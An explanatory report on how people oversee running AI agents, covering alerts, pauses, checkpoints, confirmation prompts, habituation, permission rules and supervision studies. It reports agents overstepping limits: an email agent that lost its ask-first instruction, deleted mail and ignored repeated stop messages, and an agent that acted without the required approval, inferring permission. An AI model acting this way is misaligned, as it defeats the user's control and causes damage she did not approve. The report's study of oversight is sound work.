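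Those thresholds can be misleading for agents because they count every judgement an aid makes, including each time it correctly raises no alert. The check in the 500-action job is right about 95 percent of the time, well above either threshold, although 14 of every 15 alerts are false. A check that never raised an alert would be right 99.6 percent of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point that when most actions are harmless, false alarms determine whether people can use the alerts. A company should report the share of alerts that are right and the number a user gets in a week.

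### Pausing when the request leaves a choice open

Alerts about open choices are much more likely to be warranted than alerts about off-task actions, because open choices are far more common. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) had four blind or low-vision people use a browser agent for their own tasks for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks, but it had completed only 189 correctly. In another 182, it had made a choice that belonged to the user, either because the command left out a detail such as a travel date (107 cases) or because several options fitted the command equally well (75 cases). One person asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price.

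When the researchers reviewed some of these tasks with the participants, they found that in 95 percent of the ambiguous situations the participants had not known there was a choice, so they could not have asked the agent to stop and let them decide.

In the interruption rule, *p* is high here because an open choice affected 38 percent of the tasks that the agent reported finishing. A useful response is also likely, since the user knows which flavour she likes and doesn't have to diagnose anything.

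Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built, looks for such choices at every step. It writes and answers questions such as whether several options match the command or whether the command leaves something out. If any answer is yes, it checks whether it has collected enough detail for the user to decide. If it hasn't, it keeps working, for example by sorting the products by price. Once it has enough, it pauses and shows a short form with the options.

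The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause at a particular step. Morae paused at the right step in 65.6 percent of the tasks that needed it, and 59.7 percent of its pauses were correct. OpenAI's Operator scored 50.8 and 58.7 percent on the same measures. On tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded 44.8 percent of the time and Operator 55.5 percent, probably in part because Morae paused needlessly. Both agents used models that are now old, so current ones may well be better at judging when to pause.

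Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried the agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae they made more choices that matched their preferences (an average of 4.03, compared with 2.98 with Operator), and they all preferred it. They also took longer, averaging 129 seconds per task compared with 87. The extra 42 seconds seem worthwhile for someone who did not know that the water came in other flavours, but they might not if the agent asked about every purchase.

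Morae's questions are about gaps in the user's command, but the child's ticket price is missing from the website. A designer could add a question such as "Does this comparison use any figure I have not found?" The agent would then pause on the ticket page, before its guess affected anything. The parent might remember that her nephew's ticket cost $20 last summer, or tell the agent to phone.

People differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. One participant was happy to let Morae continue without pausing but thought other blind users would want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Turan found similar variation among three simulated reviewers, each a language model playing a different character. The cautious one judged 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one judged 87 safe, so a single threshold would not suit both.

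### Where to place checks in a long run

An agent can also stop at planned points to let the operator inspect its work, whether or not anything looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues worked out where these points should go. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants typically waited for the final result before checking it. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid every later step.

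Their model estimates how long each of these activities would take for every possible placement of checks. It works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the placement with the lowest expected total time.

A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Suppose every step has the same chance *q* of an error, a check takes *t*₁ seconds, inspecting one step takes *t*₂ and redoing one takes *t*₃. With *n* steps between checks, an error falls on average halfway along, so the operator inspects about *n*/2 steps and the agent redoes about *n*/2. The expected time per step is roughly

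*t*₁/*n* + *qn*(*t*₂ + *t*₃)/2

which is lowest when *n* = √(2*t*₁ / (*q*(*t*₂ + *t*₃))). If a check takes 20 seconds, inspecting a step 5 and redoing one 20, an agent that errs in one step in eight should stop about every four steps. An agent that errs in two steps out of 500 should stop every 20. It makes about 31 times fewer errors but needs only about five or six times fewer checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the planned checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. They shortened runs by about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late. Six of each person's seven runs contained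 an error, so these reductions apply to runs that go wrong, and extra checks only add time to a run without errors.

The model assumes that people recognise an error when they reach a check. In the first study, they failed to identify the error in five of 40 runs. In two of those, this was because it was unclear what counted as wrong, such as when an agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. A guessed ticket price could also pass every planned check this way. The model also accounts only for time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. For the aquarium, this would mean one early check, once the agent has set out what it will compare, and another before it pays.

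Many current products stop often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At that rate, a 500-action job would need about 50 interventions. The paper also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the second needed 29.6 percent, presumably because the second system's doubtful cases were easier to pick out. An agent that can identify its doubtful cases may therefore save its operator more time than one that is slightly more accurate.

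### Whether there is time to stop

An alert about an action that is still to come is useful only if everything that follows from it happens in time:

detecting + noticing + deciding + stopping < time left before the irreversible step

In Ning and colleagues' experiments, a step took 28.1 seconds on average, including 7.2 seconds for the check. Suppose the parent's agent strays onto a reseller's website six steps before it pays, which leaves about 169 seconds to stop it. The check takes 7 seconds, and she looks at her phone two minutes later. She then needs 40 seconds to understand the alert and 15 seconds to find and press the stop button. That adds up to 182 seconds, so the agent has already paid.

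A faster check would hardly help, because most of the time is spent waiting for the operator to notice. She would have as long as she needed if the agent stopped before the payment and waited for her.

An operator who has time to respond to an alert must also be able to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, covers whether the person has the authority and skill to intervene, and whether an intervention is available and workable in the situation.

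A widely reported incident in February 2026 shows how the last part, stopping, can fail. Willison (2026) reproduces the account of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, and describes her screenshot of her conversation with OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room. The agent lost her instruction as a result.

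At 6:00 PM, while the agent was running commands to clear out her old mail, she asked it what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

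In a Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) gives the same account of the test inbox, the deletions and the run to the computer, and reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Yue's screenshot is the only source for the times.

Yue noticed the problem from the commands in the chat, without an alert, and decided within about a minute that the agent must stop. She spent the next two minutes sending it messages, which achieved nothing. An alert at 5:59 would only have let her start sending the same ineffective messages slightly earlier. She also knew how to end the processes on her computer, which many users don't.

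Two changes would probably have prevented most of the damage. Her rule about asking first existed only as a sentence in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. If she had been able to set the rule in the software that runs the agent, that software could have held back the first deletion. She also needed a stop button on her phone that ended the run directly. A "stop" message is more text for the agent to interpret, and an agent that has gone off task may misinterpret it.

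If the agent waits for an answer, it may miss an offer that is about to expire. If Saturday's tickets are selling out, the parent could lose them by not answering for an hour, so she might want to tell the agent beforehand to buy them below a certain price. The annual passes will still be on sale tomorrow, so the agent shouldn't buy them if she doesn't answer.

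## Confirmation prompts and whether people read them

With a confirmation prompt, the agent waits for the parent's answer before it pays. Nothing more happens until she responds, so she can't miss the prompt for long, as she could an alert, but she can still approve it without reading it.

Confirmation prompts are among the most common safeguards in agent products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found them in 15 of the 21 systems it examined.

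### What triggers a prompt and what approval permits

Companies differ on when an agent should ask for confirmation. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its Work agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default for agents that businesses build in ChatGPT, though whoever sets up the agent can change it. ChatGPT's cloud browser has a narrower rule. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it is designed to ask before actions that may be hard to undo or may commit the user to something, such as a payment.

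None of these rules would produce a prompt for the guessed child's price. The first prompt would come at payment, and some products would stop before then. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions its browser agent may not take, even with the user's permission, and ChatGPT's cloud browser couldn't complete payments when it launched. With such products, the parent would have to place the order herself, which takes longer but gives her a reason to look at what she is buying.

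A ChatGPT approval card names the app and describes the proposed action. OpenAI advises users to check the website, recipient, item, date and price before confirming anything in the cloud browser. The parent could check all of these without discovering the guess.

The buttons differ in how much they permit. The table draws on Anthropic's guide and on OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

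| Button | What it permits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Allow once" | This action |
| ChatGPT: "Allow low-risk actions" | This action, and later low-risk ones through the same connected account |
| ChatGPT: "Always allow" (only for some personal accounts) | This action, and later supported ones without repeated prompts |
| Claude in Chrome: "Allow this action" | This action |
| Claude in Chrome: "Always allow actions on this site" | Later actions on the site, except downloading files, entering sensitive information and granting authorisations |

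When a user clicks one of the broader buttons to approve a harmless calendar entry, she also decides about entries she hasn't seen. With "Allow low-risk actions", the software determines which of those count as low-risk. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that no product they examined had a principled way to narrow it again.

It can also be hard to tell which actions need approval. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail freely. Once a session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had access to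 a folder, users could not withdraw it. The companies have since changed these products. A draft email does no harm, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that the agent did nothing requiring approval if she saw no prompt.

### What people did with older prompts

Phones and browsers showed people similar prompts long before agents did. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android phones showed before installing an app. It listed what the app would be able to use, such as the camera or text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and observed and interviewed another 25.

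In both the survey and the smaller interview group, 17 percent of people paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. In the interview group, 42 percent didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The questions were strict. For instance, people had to know that permission to read a calendar doesn't include permission to edit it. Among the interviewees, 24 percent showed a competent though imperfect understanding.

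Most survey respondents said they had decided against an app because of its permissions. That is probably an exaggeration, because only 20 percent of the people interviewed could give details of such a case. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews. That could work for an app, which requests the same permissions from all its users. The parent's agent proposes its payment only to her, so nobody else can read the prompt and warn her.

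Browser warnings did much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used browser records of what Chrome and Firefox users did after more than 25 million security warnings. Some warned that a site might contain harmful software or be a fake set up to steal passwords. Others warned of a problem with a site's certificate, which proves the site's identity. The table shows how often people continued to the site anyway. The figure for Chrome's certificate warning is from a Dark Reading news report on the study, *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

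| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software or fake site | 10% | 25% |
| Certificate problem | 33% | 70% |

In three of the four cases most people turned back, including nine in ten at Firefox's warnings about dangerous sites, so the belief that nobody heeds warnings is wrong. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which 70 percent of people ignored, twice the rate for Firefox's. General indifference can't explain that difference, which might come from the design of the warnings or from the kinds of people who used each browser. Continuing wasn't always a mistake, since a legitimate site can have a faulty certificate.

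An agent's prompt is more like the Android screen than a browser warning. A browser warning described a specific danger, and users could avoid it by leaving a page they might not have needed. The Android screen appeared after users had chosen an app, and refusing meant going without it. Similarly, the parent has asked for aquarium passes and won't get them from the agent unless she approves.

### What repetition does to attention

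Agents also ask for confirmation far more often than browsers show warnings, which leads to habituation, where people respond less to a signal as it is repeated. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition.

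In a 2018 study, Vance, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined during the week but partly recovered from one day to the next. They also ran a three-week experiment in which people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less. Both results suggest that twenty prompts in one afternoon will get less attention than twenty spread over a month.

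In these studies, warnings that changed their appearance from one time to the next held attention better in the scanner, and people using phones heeded them for longer. An agent's maker could easily copy the idea, but it only helps people look at the prompt. Looking may not be enough, as with the pilots and the wrong mode labels. A new colour wouldn't show the parent that the agent guessed a price.

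### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in its first account of Claude Code's auto mode that users accepted 93 percent of the product's permission prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97 percent and took it as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

Users may approve confirmation prompts without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't show that they do. If 97 percent of requests are harmless, a user who reads every one and judges it correctly will approve 97 percent. In a job of 500 actions, two of them off task, a user who catches both approves 99.6 percent and a user who never reads approves 100 percent. A company looking only at approval rates could hardly tell these two users apart.

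Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed and 3 percent of its individual permission requests, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. The two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, though, because people may reject a plan when they can think of a better one.

Researchers can test whether people read prompts by planting a request that everyone should refuse and counting how many people refuse it. They can also measure how long people take to respond. At four words a second, someone who approves a 40-word prompt after two seconds can't have read more than a fifth of it. A third method is to ask people straight afterwards what they approved, much as the webcam researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. Planted requests are the best of these tests, because people can look at a prompt for ten seconds without reading it,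 and can forget something they did read.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk evidently doesn't make people read the prompts, though heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Reviewing the code carefully doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent can read a secret file without leaving any trace in the code.

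By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5 percent the rule covered every command, and for another 43 percent it covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. These users had evidently decided that the prompts weren't worth their time.

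### What happened when researchers planted bad requests

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. The check had missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so having a person review the commands it let through would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. People might do better if they had fewer prompts to read and were protecting their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But these factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

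The commands were technical, and the testers were there to do programming work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people more like the parent, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar entries and an airport trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's request and seven went beyond it, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading the user's private messages.

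One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94 percent of the necessary actions and 40 percent of the unrequested ones, so they were telling the two apart. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt, long enough to read a sentence or two.

The 40 percent rate includes a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. Many people would call that helpful, and without it the rate falls to 32 percent. About a third agreed to the insurance, and seven let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

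This is much better than the result for Anthropic's testers, who approved 86 percent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants had a short session, plain descriptions and familiar subjects, and they should have refused more than a third of the requests. A real agent would overstep far less often, so its operator would have less reason to expect a problem. Over months of use, people would probably do worse than Yan's participants. But no real money or messages were at risk, which may have made the participants less careful.

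### Asking less often

Anthropic responded to the approval figures by having Claude Code ask less often. In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review those edits afterwards with version control, which records every change. The remaining actions go to the automatic check, unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and the company announced in October that it would extend the mode to most of its apps.

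Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Anthropic concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The parent might well check every purchase carefully if her agent makes only one a month.

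Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules beforehand. Yan had a second group of 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For a third group of 44, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the users, including all seven that they had not requested.

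| | Asked about every action | Model cleared some actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in all | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules were the worst protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant tried to act, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so those who did answer may have been more permissive. But that can't explain the whole difference, since this group blocked less even counting automatic refusals.

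Yan couldn't determine why the participants who had written the rules approved so much. Perhaps writing them made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. Participants reported feeling very much in control with all three designs, so a company can't judge by users' sense of control whether its prompts protect them.

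The rules would have worked better if more people had chosen "never". Every attempt to access private information in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without hurting the task. Only 10 of the 35 chose it. The others couldn't have known that every attempt would be unrequested, and it was reasonable to keep their options open, but how well "ask" protects a person depends on how carefully she reads the prompts.

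### Asking only about what can't be undone

ChatGPT's cloud browser and Claude Code's auto mode both take into account whether the user can reverse an action. This makes sense because a prompt is most valuable when the action can't be undone. In the aquarium example, the parent would get one prompt, at the payment, and none for the dozen page loads before it.

But she can only undo an error that she notices. If the aquarium offers refunds for 14 days and she never learns that the agent guessed, the purchase is as permanent as one without refunds. The rule can also fail to cover actions that change nothing. Reading private messages or bank records leaves them unchanged, but the user can't undo their disclosure to the agent's maker or to a website the agent passes them to. In Yan's first group, 35 percent of people approved each of these actions.

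For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. This would save the user a click but protect them only if they were looking at the screen. Yan hasn't tested the countdown, and neither Yan's experiment nor Anthropic's compared prompting only for irreversible actions with prompting for everything, so the case for limiting prompts in this way rests mostly on reasoning.

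### Saying what will happen

People can't make a good decision about an action if the prompt doesn't show its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User approval, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the script contains.

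The same problem can occur without any code. "Allow the agent to pay $370 to the aquarium?" is accurate and easy to read, but unlike the three-level message, it doesn't show the parent that the agent guessed the child's price or that the passes may be the worse deal.

Plain wording alone won't stop people from approving actions they didn't request. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and people still approved 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Everyone saw the same descriptions, so the experiment can't show how much the descriptions helped.

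In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A prompt for the travel insurance could therefore read "Add travel insurance for $12. You did not ask for this." The second sentence would depend on a model's judgement and would sometimes be wrong, but it would point out what a third of Yan's first group overlooked or didn't mind. Salerno and colleagues also want prompts to show whether the user can reverse an action. These proposals come from what practitioners said about their work, and nobody has yet shown that they make people refuse more bad requests.

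### Requiring a choice

People can click "Allow" by reflex, but they have to think at least briefly to pick between options or fill in a number. Morae used short forms of this kind, which helped its blind and low-vision users get what they preferred but added 42 seconds per task.

Research outside AI agents supports the same conclusion. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. Participants followed bad advice less often with these designs than when the AI only explained its recommendation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which helps explain why companies rarely use them.

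In the aquarium run, the agent could ask "What does a ticket for a five-year-old cost? I couldn't find the price and guessed $25." The parent can't answer without considering the ticket price, which is the one fact that matters. At her rate of $2 for six minutes, 42 extra seconds cost her about 23 cents. If one run in 20 contained the $10 mistake and she caught half of them, she would save an average of 25 cents per run, which is barely more. If the question appears only when the agent has guessed something, a mistake is much more likely and she saves well over 23 cents on average. She'll probably learn to type any number just to dismiss the question if it appears in every run.

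Users also need more than one way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing the rejection of a single action from the rejection of a whole approach. If the parent refuses a payment to a ticket reseller, the agent might try another reseller, even though she may have meant that it should buy only from the aquarium or not buy anything.

### Predicting what the user would answer

Software could also learn from a person's earlier answers and stop asking when it can predict the next one. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant and decide which of their data it could share in various situations. They then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from that person's past decisions and those of similar people.

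The model was right 85.1 percent of the time. For a new user with no history, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and learning from one to four of the user's earlier requests added 10.8 percentage points. Limiting the model to high-confidence answers raised accuracy to 94.4 percent but left more decisions to the user.

At the overall rate, an agent making 20 such decisions a week would get about three wrong. At 94.4 percent accuracy, it would be wrong on about one in every 18 decisions it made by itself. How much an error matters depends on its direction. If the agent wrongly withholds the children's ages, the parent has to type them in, but if it wrongly shares them with a reseller, she can't undo the disclosure.

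A more basic problem is that the model learns to predict what people choose, which may not be good for them. Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave too much permission or too little. Real approval histories could be worse. If users approve 97 percent of prompts, a program that always predicts "approve" will be 97 percent accurate but never stop anything. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

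Wu and colleagues' model also covers only access to data. It might learn that the parent shares her children's ages with ticket sites, but not whether $25 is the right price for a ticket. For payments, a company could use the history more cautiously, as Yan suggests, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after several approved purchases from the aquarium's shop, the agent might offer to skip the prompt there for anything under $20. The parent would make one decision about a limit she can understand, and a $370 payment would still need her approval.

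## How often users catch a running agent's mistakes

Most products combine several of these aids. The parent might agree to the agent's plan, glance at a live view while she cooks, and answer a prompt before the agent pays. In tests, people who had several aids at once stopped many of the mistakes that were visible or that the agent asked about, but far fewer of the silent ones. In the study with the clearest count, programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent faults in an agent's code and felt confident about most of the faults they missed.

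### Live views, required watching and takeover

Many browser agents split the screen, with the agent's plan in words on one side and a live view of the browser on the other. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Browser Use as examples. Operator also had a watch mode, in which the user could follow the agent, override an action and let the agent resume.

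Feng and colleagues thought regulators could require a watch mode, which would bring the parent back to her screen on sensitive sites. But airline pilots have looked straight at a wrong mode label and missed the error, so making her watch the screen can't guarantee that she will catch the agent's mistakes.

With takeover, the user does a step by hand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that Operator let people take control of the browser whenever they needed to. This would suit the aquarium task well, provided the parent knew that the price for a five-year-old was missing. She could take over on the ticket page, find the price or phone to ask, and then hand the browser back.

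In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues assign each user control a different purpose. A preview of the plan shows the user the intended work before the agent does anything consequential. Confirmation is for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Pausing and takeover are for situations that change faster than the user could otherwise correct them, such as when the last tickets are selling out.

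The person who answers the agent's questions doesn't have to be the one who gave it the task. Microsoft's documentation for its computer-using agents describes a setting that sends the agent's requests for confirmation or information to a chosen person. This works in an office, where a colleague may know the answer, but it doesn't help when the agent guesses instead of asking.

### Planning prevents more than watching corrects

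*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of supervising an agent, tested with 48 people in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how involved the person stayed while the agent worked. The agent took problematic actions less often with strategies that had the person deal with a plan. But those strategies did not improve people's correction of problematic actions as much, once the actions were visible.

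This makes sense, because users have more time to fix a plan than to correct a running agent. If the parent asked only for a comparison and the plan ends with "buy the cheaper option", she can take as long as she needs to spot that line and delete it before the run starts. To correct the same mistake during the run, she has to be watching when the checkout page opens, recognise that the agent shouldn't be there and stop it before it pays.

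Users also can't catch mistakes by reviewing a plan if the agent hasn't made them yet. The parent would be right to approve the step "find the ticket prices", because the agent writes it before finding that the aquarium's site has no price for a five-year-old.

Planning may therefore leave behind the mistakes that are hardest to correct. Suppose that 100 runs would produce 30 mistakes, 20 obvious and 10 silent, and that users correct 80 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the silent ones. They correct 17 of the 30, or 57 percent, and 13 go uncorrected. If reviewing the plan first prevents 15 of the obvious mistakes, users correct only 5 of the other 15, or 33 percent, but 10 go uncorrected instead of 13. In this invented example, planning makes users safer while making them look worse at supervising. Companies comparing designs should therefore count the mistakes that remain at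 the end of a run.

Chen and colleagues also found that giving people a control did not ensure they used it. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed, at the time, to need their judgement. No strategy got the best rating on every measure, and the clearest differences between situations were in how much participants trusted the agent.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

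A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Tang and colleagues built 16 websites in the style of popular shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They had 22 people do eight tasks alone and supervise Operator on the other eight. They did not tell the participants that the study was about manipulation.

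Participants supervised the agent by watching recordings of its runs beside its text panel. They could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting it play, or refuse them by skipping the rest. The table shows how often participants avoided the manipulation. The researchers had also tested Operator without a supervisor. In the tasks in the first five rows, it stopped to ask the user something, and in the other eleven it avoided the manipulation on its own.

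| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

Results were better with supervision in ten of the sixteen tasks and worse in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without supervision. Tang and colleagues count those four as improvements, which overstates the benefit of supervision.

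The last row reflects Operator's performance more than its supervisors', since the agent had handled those sites well by itself. The first five rows are a better test of the supervisors, and their average rose from 33 to 54 percent. People evidently benefit when an agent stops at a doubtful point, but they still gave in to the manipulation almost half the time. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures in individual rows are rough estimates.

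Avoiding a manipulation is also easier than noticing it. Participants often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task protected them even if they hadn't noticed the manipulation. Participants avoided manipulations more often in supervised tasks than in tasks they did alone, but noticed them slightly less often. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed a manipulative design, 66 percent of the answers after supervised tasks were "no", compared with 59 percent after tasks done alone.

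The two-panel display contributed to the problem. Most participants moved their attention between the text and the live view, though some relied on the text alone. Eight said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to work out why the agent had made a choice, since the display showed what it was doing but not why. Interpreting the agent took attention away from the web page.

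Their attention also followed the agent's actions. Four people paid attention only to the product it had selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said of the alternatives. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but later went back to the page and realised they were probably too small. Similarly, the parent might watch her agent add a family pass to the basket and never see a cheaper offer higher up the page.

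Recordings are an imperfect test of supervision because participants couldn't take over from the agent, and the money and personal details were fictional. But participants were there to watch the agent, which many people at home would not do.

### Programmers and silent faults

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least some Python supervised a coding agent on six small programming tasks. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks.

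Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 percent), even though they could reopen the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, and they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to add up a club member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should have been zero.

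Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each of the 71 defects.

| What the participant did | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more cases without a targeted check. From the second row down, about seven in eight cases make it through each step. The largest drop comes earlier, between making any check and making a targeted one. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

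The parent could easily do the same. If she asks the agent whether it is sure the passes are cheaper, it will probably redo the arithmetic, which was already right. Asking which page gives the price for a five-year-old would reveal that the agent guessed it. That question takes no more effort and no technical knowledge, but she has to think of it herself unless the display shows that one price has no source.

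Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. In the second half, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent. They went beyond the required tests about as often as before (91 percent of cases, compared with about 92 percent), but they got better at recognising a defect when the evidence was in front of them. Their checks also seem to have become more specific, though that change could be chance. Practice may account for some of the gain.

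### Feeling vigilant, acting vigilant and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues measured three kinds of oversight separately. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find the fault and deal with it.

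People's confidence was almost useless as a guide to the third. In 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where people missed a silent defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. It fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they saw their first results, a difference that could be due to chance.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave high ratings weren't any more thorough than people who gave low ones. A product could therefore use a rating below an operator's usual level as some evidence that she checked less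 carefully, but a single rating would reveal very little.

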